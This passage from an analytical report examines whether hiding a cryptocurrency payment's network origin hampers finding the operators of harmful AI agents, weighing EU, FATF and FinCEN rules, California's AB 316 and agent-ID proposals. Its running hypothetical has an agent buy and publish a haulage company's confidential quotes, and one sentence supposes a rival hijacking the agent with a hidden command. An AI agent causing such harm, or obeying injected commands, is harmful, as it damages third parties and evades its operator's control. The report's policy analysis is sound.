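One Monero experiment dates from April 2024 and another from January 2025. Most of the target nodes ran version 0.18.3.1, and the software may have changed since then. If Monero's developers adopt the main proposal, the study's findings will apply only to payments made before the change.

Bitcoin Core changed faster. Its developers released private broadcast in April 2026 and disclosed the flaw in June. In late October, they skipped version 32.0 because of last-minute problems and released 32.1 instead (fanquake, *Release Schedule for 32.1*, 2026). According to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Core 32.1 Arrives With Privacy Fixes and New Compatibility Checks* (2026), version 32.1 fixes a possible IP address leak in one private broadcast configuration. This leak may or may not be the June flaw.

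Suppose the consultancy's node sent the $25 payment with `sendrawtransaction`, and a spy node received it directly. What the spy could record depends on the software and its settings:

| Sender's software | IP address the spy could see | Would the spy know that this node created the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version without private broadcast or Tor | The consultancy's | No, the node might have relayed it |
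| 31.0 with private broadcast on | Usually none or a Tor exit's, but the consultancy's if the flaw occurred | Yes |
| 31.1 with private broadcast on | None or a Tor exit's | Yes, but not whose node it was |

The answers in the last column would change if developers added decoys.

Older software can also contain weaknesses that nobody has yet reported. On 25 November 2026 Abubakar Sadiq Ismail, a Bitcoin Core contributor, showed that the way the built-in wallet rebroadcasts stuck transactions can link a Bitcoin address to the IP address of the node that tracks it. Faisal reports in *Bitcoin Core Privacy Flaw Can Link a Wallet Address to Its IP* (2026) that the method identified the right node in all 30 simulations. However, a method that worked only 90% of the time would still do this about once in 24 sets of 30, and simulations leave out much of what happens on the live network. Koshy and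 colleagues had already found in their 2012 data that repeated announcements could expose a node, and Ismail's result suggests that they still can.

An expert judging a record from a spy node would need to know when the payment spread, which version the sender's node ran and whether private broadcast was on. The listener can supply the time. Nodes usually send their peers the name and version of their software, so a careful listener may have the version too, but a node can send a false name, as LinkingLion's connections did. The private broadcast setting is on the operator's machine, so the haulage company could ask for it only after finding the operator.

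## Whether hiding the origin undermines accountability rules

Dandelion++, Tor and private broadcast make it harder to find the machine that sent a payment. This weakens accountability only if someone needs that machine to find the person responsible. Most current rules rely instead on a company that knows its customer's name. Evidence of where a transaction started matters most when no such company was involved.

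### The international standard on payment information

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, which countries write into their own laws. Its Recommendation 16 requires payment companies to send information about the payer along with the payment. For crypto, people call this the travel rule.

FATF (2025) revised the recommendation in June 2025. The chain of responsibility now starts with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction. For cross-border peer-to-peer payments above $1,000 or €1,000, the payer's name, address and date of birth should accompany the payment. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from most of these requirements. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. On 24 June 2026, FATF began consulting on draft guidance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's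 *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that FATF did not apply the revised text directly to crypto companies. FATF covers them through a separate framework for new technologies, which since 2019 has included a similar duty to obtain, hold and share the names of the sender and recipient.

All these duties fall on an institution. If an agent signs a payment with its own key and its operator's node sends it, no institution receives an instruction, so nobody has to pass on a name.

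### EU rules on crypto transfers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) makes the crypto part of the standard binding law. When a customer sends crypto through a provider, such as an exchange or a company that holds wallets, the provider must supply the customer's name, ledger address, and either a postal address with identification numbers or a date and place of birth. It must verify these details before the transfer. The recipient's provider must check that the information has arrived and can reject the transfer if it hasn't.

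These duties apply to transfers of any size. According to the regulation's preamble, criminals could otherwise split a large transfer into many small ones, using one-time addresses and automated processes. The duties therefore cover a $25 payment if a provider handles it.

Many agents hold their own keys and pay from what the regulation calls a self-hosted address, which is not linked to any provider. Suppose the consultancy bought $500 of crypto at an EU exchange and had it sent to its agent's self-hosted address. The exchange must obtain and hold the details of both sender and recipient. Above €1,000, it must also assess whether its customer controls the receiving address, but for $500 it can usually rely on what the customer tells it. Even so, when the agent later pays for the haulage rates, the exchange has a record connecting the consultancy's verified name to the agent's address.

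The $25 payment may be outside the regulation, which excludes person-to-person transfers made without a provider. If the agent and the seller both use self-hosted addresses, nobody has to record either name. Companies that only supply infrastructure, such as internet and cloud providers, are also exempt unless they carry out transfers themselves. This exemption probably covers RPC providers and node operators, though the regulation does not mention them.

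Providers do not have to supply an IP address. They can also exchange the required details separately from the transaction, as long as the details arrive before or with the transfer. A provider's record therefore stays the same whether the transaction spreads by diffusion, along a stem or through Tor.

The record is of limited use to a private victim. The regulation requires providers to answer enquiries only from the authorities that fight money laundering and terrorist financing, and lets them use the data only for that purpose. The haulage company would have to obtain the consultancy's name under another law, probably through a court.

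The preamble also classes technologies that enhance anonymity, such as privacy wallets and mixers, as high-risk. Providers may have to make further checks on transfers that involve these technologies. They probably could not do this for stem-and-fluff relaying, because by the time a transaction reaches most of the network, nothing in it shows whether it began on a stem.

### The coming ban on anonymous accounts and coins

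A second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, will extend general anti-money-laundering duties to more crypto companies from 10 July 2027. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it bans anonymous crypto accounts and privacy coins but doesn't cover makers of wallet hardware and software who don't control the wallets.

The ban restricts what providers may offer, so it would not stop an operator from running a node. Monero would probably fall under the ban because its ledger conceals who paid whom and how much. Its use of Dandelion++ would add little to the case for including it. If Bitcoin adopted Dandelion++, its ledger would be as readable as before, so it would be hard to justify calling Bitcoin a privacy coin for that reason alone. Both judgements are inferences, and courts have yet to interpret the ban.

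### FinCEN's proposal on mixing

FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces the laws against money laundering, has come closer to asking for network evidence. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) would require financial institutions to report transactions they know or suspect involve mixing that has a foreign connection. They would have to report within 30 days and include the customer's name, date of birth and tax number, the wallet addresses, and any IP addresses and time stamps associated with the transaction.

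FinCEN wanted the IP addresses so it could study where mixing takes place. An institution would have to report only what it already had, and would not need to contact the other party. It would usually have the IP address its customer logged in from. The proposal would not require institutions to run listening nodes or work out where a transaction entered the network.

FinCEN defines mixing broadly, as any way of facilitating transactions that obscures their source, destination or amount, regardless of the protocol, and a "mixer" can be a piece of code. Stem-and-fluff relaying probably falls outside this definition, because it leaves the paying address visible on the ledger and all six of FinCEN's examples concern the movement of funds, such as pooling money from several people, splitting payments or swapping one currency for another. Read literally, though, the definition might include a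 node that relays stem transactions. An agent could fall under it more easily than a node, since another of the examples is sending funds through a series of single-use addresses, which software can do by default.

The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026), published in March, still described the measure as a proposal. In July 2025, a presidential working group had recommended that the Treasury consider next steps for the measure, with attention to privacy and regulatory burden. FinCEN had separately proposed that banks and money services businesses keep records of transfers above $3,000 involving self-hosted wallets and report those above $10,000. The Treasury withdrew that proposal in April 2024, according to CryptoSlate (2026).

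### California's AB 316

California's law applies later, after a victim has found someone to sue. Civil Code section 1714.46, added by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. If the haulage company sued in California, the consultancy could not defend itself by saying that the agent had bought and published the quotes on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do so. If a rival had hijacked the agent with a hidden command, the consultancy could argue that the rival had caused the loss.

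AB 316 doesn't require anyone to keep records or register an agent. It makes finding the operator more worthwhile by removing one of the operator's defences, but it doesn't help a victim who has only a ledger address.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who must know or answer for whom | Role of IP addresses or relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 16 | Revised in 2025, with a deadline at the end of 2030 | The institution that takes the instruction must know the payer | None in FATF's summary |
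| EU 2023/1113 | In force | A crypto provider must know its customer and record the other party | None |
| EU 2024/1624 | Applies from July 2027 | Providers may not keep anonymous accounts | None in the ban on accounts and coins |
| FinCEN's mixing proposal | Still a proposal in March 2026 | Institutions would report customers linked to mixing | IP addresses the institution already has |
| AB 316 | In effect | Developers and users of an AI must answer for it in court | None |

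US law also treats the people who keep a ledger running as a separate group. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, excludes those who validate transactions or operate a distributed ledger from its definition of a digital asset service provider.

### Proposals for identifying agents

Some researchers want agents to carry identification so that nobody has to trace them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, linked to information that others can look up. They propose this partly because investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident. They think the case for identifiers is strongest where an AI can have a large effect, for instance by making financial transactions.

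In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose that users formally delegate limited authority to an agent, so that a website could check whom the agent acts for and what it may do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Evidence of who is responsible would therefore come from an existing account.

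Ramil and colleagues also want a responsible human to sign for each agent, and they add two checks on the agent itself. One ties its identity to a particular AI model, and the other compares its behaviour over time with what that model should do. The checks are meant to detect an operator who registers a harmless model and later swaps it for another. Neither would identify the operator, since the same model can run in thousands of agents.

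The same paper mentions binding collateral to an agent's actions in advance, which could in principle compensate a victim who never learns the operator's name. But the freight agent's wallet held $500 and the haulage company lost $40,000, so collateral proportionate to the agent's spending would cover little of the damage.

According to Gong, markets need a way to identify who authorised an agent's action and what limits applied, and to reconstruct the action afterwards. Traditional finance deals with this through account opening and identity checks. On a public ledger, software can control an address and start trading without these steps.

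Technical standards for filling this gap are at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents had been finalized, though they note that developers already use many draft standards. The U.S. Treasury plans to work with the standards agency NIST and international bodies on digital identity, but its report discusses this mainly as a way for financial institutions to check their customers, rather than for agents to identify themselves.

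An agent would present any of these credentials directly to the website or seller it deals with, so how its payment spreads through the network would not matter. However, the haulage company would need to get the credential from the seller. A seller who traded in confidential quotes has good reason not to cooperate, and had little reason to ask for identification in the first place.

### An agent that pays through a regulated facilitator

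Suppose the freight agent pays its $25 through x402 and the facilitator is a regulated company such as Coinbase. Network traffic would lead only to the facilitator, so stem-and-fluff relaying would make no difference.

The facilitator may not know the operator either, because its customer is the seller. If EU law treats the facilitator as a crypto provider acting for the seller, the facilitator has to obtain the name of the person behind the agent's self-hosted address. Providers usually get such details from their own customer, but the seller knows only the agent's ledger address and perhaps its IP address. The facilitator would therefore have to request more information or reject the payment.

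It is also unclear whether facilitators have this duty. The U.S. Treasury says services must register as money services businesses if they take custody of customers' funds and transmit value. In an x402 payment, the money moves directly from the agent's address to the seller's, so the facilitator never holds it. A company could therefore be regulated as an exchange and still have no duty to identify everyone whose x402 payments it submits.

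The most useful record would again be a customer file, either at the company that holds the agent's wallet or at the exchange that sold the consultancy its crypto.

### An agent with a vendor's model and its operator's node

In the second case, the agent uses a vendor's AI model but pays in bitcoin through the consultancy's own node. The vendor, the exchange that sold the bitcoin and the node's internet provider may all have the consultancy's name on record.

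Relay evidence could lead to the third of these companies, and might also help with the vendor. If the agent and the node share an internet connection, the vendor's log may contain requests from the node's IP address around the time of the payment. The vendor could then look up that address instead of searching thousands of sessions for a planted signal. This is an inference from what such logs normally contain, and it would fail if the agent and the node ran on different machines with different addresses.

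Stem-and-fluff relaying would make the IP address less reliable, but the vendor's log could make up for some of that. With 20% spies and an average stem of ten hops, the peer that hands a payment to the first spy is the true origin about 28% of the time. Say the vendor's log always contains a match for the true origin, and that 5% of innocent nodes would also match by chance. A match then raises the probability that the named node is the origin to

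0.28/(0.28 + 0.72 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

The 5% is invented for illustration. It would be higher for a node on a busy office connection where many people use the same vendor. The calculation also assumes that a spy saw the payment and that someone with the right to request the vendor's data has done so.

### An agent run entirely on its operator's machines

The third operator downloads an AI model and runs it on a computer at home. The agent pays through a node there, using bitcoin it earned by selling reports. No vendor has a log, and no exchange has sold the agent its funds. If the seller the agent pays also uses a self-hosted address, the EU's transfer rules don't apply.

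The operator's internet provider knows who the subscriber is, but an investigator must first give the provider an IP address. Relay evidence could supply that address, so in this case stem-and-fluff relaying might remove a lead that no other payment record could replace.

An IP address may still be available from the file-sharing site where the freight agent downloaded a file or the forum where it posted its report, since both servers received a connection from it. If the forum kept its logs, a court could order it to disclose the address. That would be better evidence than a first-spy estimate, because a forum receives the connection directly. The log would also link the address to the harmful post, so the haulage company would not have to prove that the $25 payment and the post came from the same agent.

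If the operator used Tor to reach the forum, the investigator would find only a Tor exit. But an operator who takes that precaution can also send payments through Tor, with or without Dandelion++.

Origin evidence is more likely to be the only lead if the harm takes place on the ledger itself. If an agent uses a stolen key to empty someone's wallet, there may be no forum or file-sharing site for investigators to ask. They could see the thief's ledger address and wait for the money to reach an exchange, but until then the network traffic might be all they had.

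### How much hiding the origin could cost an investigator

The loss from hiding the origin depends on what other records exist. Let r be the chance that those records lead to the operator. Suppose an observer with 30% of reachable Bitcoin nodes has recorded the payment and will share the data, and that a correctly identified machine leads to the operator half the time. In Naumenko and colleagues' simulation of ordinary relaying, such an observer identified 52% of origins. With Dandelion, it could identify at most 30%.

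The network route then succeeds with a probability of 0.26 under ordinary relaying and 0.15 with Dandelion. If this route and the other records succeed or fail independently, hiding the origin reduces the overall chance of finding the operator by

(1 − r) × (0.26 − 0.15) = 0.11 × (1 − r).

The last column below multiplies this reduction by the haulage company's $40,000 loss to estimate how much less an operator would expect to pay in damages.

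| Chance that other records suffice (r) | Operator found, ordinary relaying | Operator found, Dandelion | Fall in expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 15.0% | $4,400 |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 57.5% | $2,200 |
| 0.9 | 92.6% | 91.5% | $440 |

These figures overstate how well tracing would work in practice, because few victims will find an observer with 30% of the nodes who recorded the right payment and is willing to share that record.

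The first row probably also overstates the loss. Many operators who leave no other records are trying to hide, and they can use Tor under any relay rule. A default relay scheme matters most for operators who don't try to hide but happen to leave few records, like the one with a computer at home. Nobody seems to have measured how many such operators there are.

### The case against hiding the origin

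FinCEN argued in 2023 that mixing breaks the link between the identities of senders and recipients, and that mixing services rarely, if ever, give investigators the records needed to restore it. FinCEN was discussing mixers, so applying this argument to relay schemes is an inference. The extended argument is that rules based on intermediaries fail where there are none, and an IP address may then be the only way to identify someone. A network that hides IP addresses by default protects even careless operators who would otherwise have left a trace.

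AB 316 strengthens this argument. Legislators decided in that bill that people who use an AI should not be able to blame it for the harm it does. An operator whom nobody can identify avoids the rule because they never have to defend themselves.

The best reply draws on FinCEN's own proposal, which exempts financial institutions from its definition of mixing when they pool or split funds internally, as long as they keep records of where the money came from and went. So FinCEN objected to missing records rather than to obscurity itself. Ordinary relaying doesn't supply those records. A stranger may have observed the traffic, but a rule can't depend on evidence that nobody has to collect or keep.

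That reply is a stronger argument against writing origin evidence into a rule than against using it in an investigation. Police often benefit from evidence that no one was required to collect, such as footage from a shop's camera. Someone who wants to preserve origin evidence could accept that it will usually be missing and still object to a change that makes it rarer.

### The case for hiding the origin

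Listeners, unlike providers, are unaccountable. LinkingLion has collected data from Bitcoin nodes for years, and nobody has confirmed who runs it. The European Union bars providers from using their records commercially and in principle requires them to delete the records after five years. A listener in the EU may also have duties under data protection law, but nobody can enforce them against an unidentified party. This contrast is an inference and isn't stated in the regulation.

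Any relay rule that lets the police find the origin also lets other listeners find it, because a node can't tell whether a peer belongs to the police, a data broker or a thief looking for people with large balances. Supporters of tracing could propose that the police run the listening nodes themselves, under a warrant and with published error rates. That would make the police accountable, but it wouldn't stop the others from listening.

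Listening also affects everyone who pays. Jiang contrasts two estimates of the share of transactions that involve illicit activity, less than 1% from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis and 23% from academic research. A listener who records every payment would collect data on 99 lawful payments for each illicit one if the share were 1%, and on more than three if it were 23%. The U.S. Treasury accepts that people may lawfully use mixers to keep their wealth, business payments or donations private. The same reasons apply to concealing an IP address.

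Internet and phone companies also keep records on everyone, and many countries accept this because the law restricts who may see them. So this objection applies less to an accountable company holding the data than to unknown listeners, whose records no court controls.

False accusations are another reason to hide the origin, since an innocent person's node may only have passed a payment on, but hiding the origin doesn't by itself reduce the number of errors. With 1,000 payments and 30% spies, the simulated observer names the wrong node for about 480 payments under ordinary relaying. With an average stem of ten hops, spies see about 811 of the payments. If the observer always blames the peer that handed over the payment, about 300 of these accusations are right and 511 are wrong, so innocent node owners would face slightly more accusations than under ordinary relaying.

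The stem gives node owners plausible deniability, so they would have a better answer to accusations. Courts and investigators would have to know this and take it into account. Under either relay rule, an investigator could prevent much of the harm by treating a named node only as a lead.

The last argument for hiding the origin is that investigators can identify operators by other means. According to Chainalysis figures cited by Jiang, centralised exchanges received about 60% of laundered crypto, so the money often ends up at a company that should know its customer. Where no company is involved, Jiang would rely on ledger analysis and digital identities, while both South and colleagues and Ramil and colleagues would have agents carry credentials.

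These alternatives have the same gaps as the rules. The remaining 40% of laundered funds went elsewhere, and an agent that earns and spends small sums may never need an exchange. An operator who expects trouble can decline to use credentials, just as they can decline voluntary registration. Requests for customer records are also slow, and the agent can keep acting in the meantime.

Governments could instead place duties on the companies that agents already connect to. RPC providers may receive IP addresses directly, as may the company that runs the sequencer on Base. The EU's exemption for infrastructure probably means that most of them don't have to record anything. If they had to keep connection logs for a limited time and disclose them only to a court, investigators could obtain stronger evidence than a listening node provides, without needing payments to spread in a traceable way. But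 the logs would also cover every lawful customer, and they would not include an operator who runs a model and a node at home.
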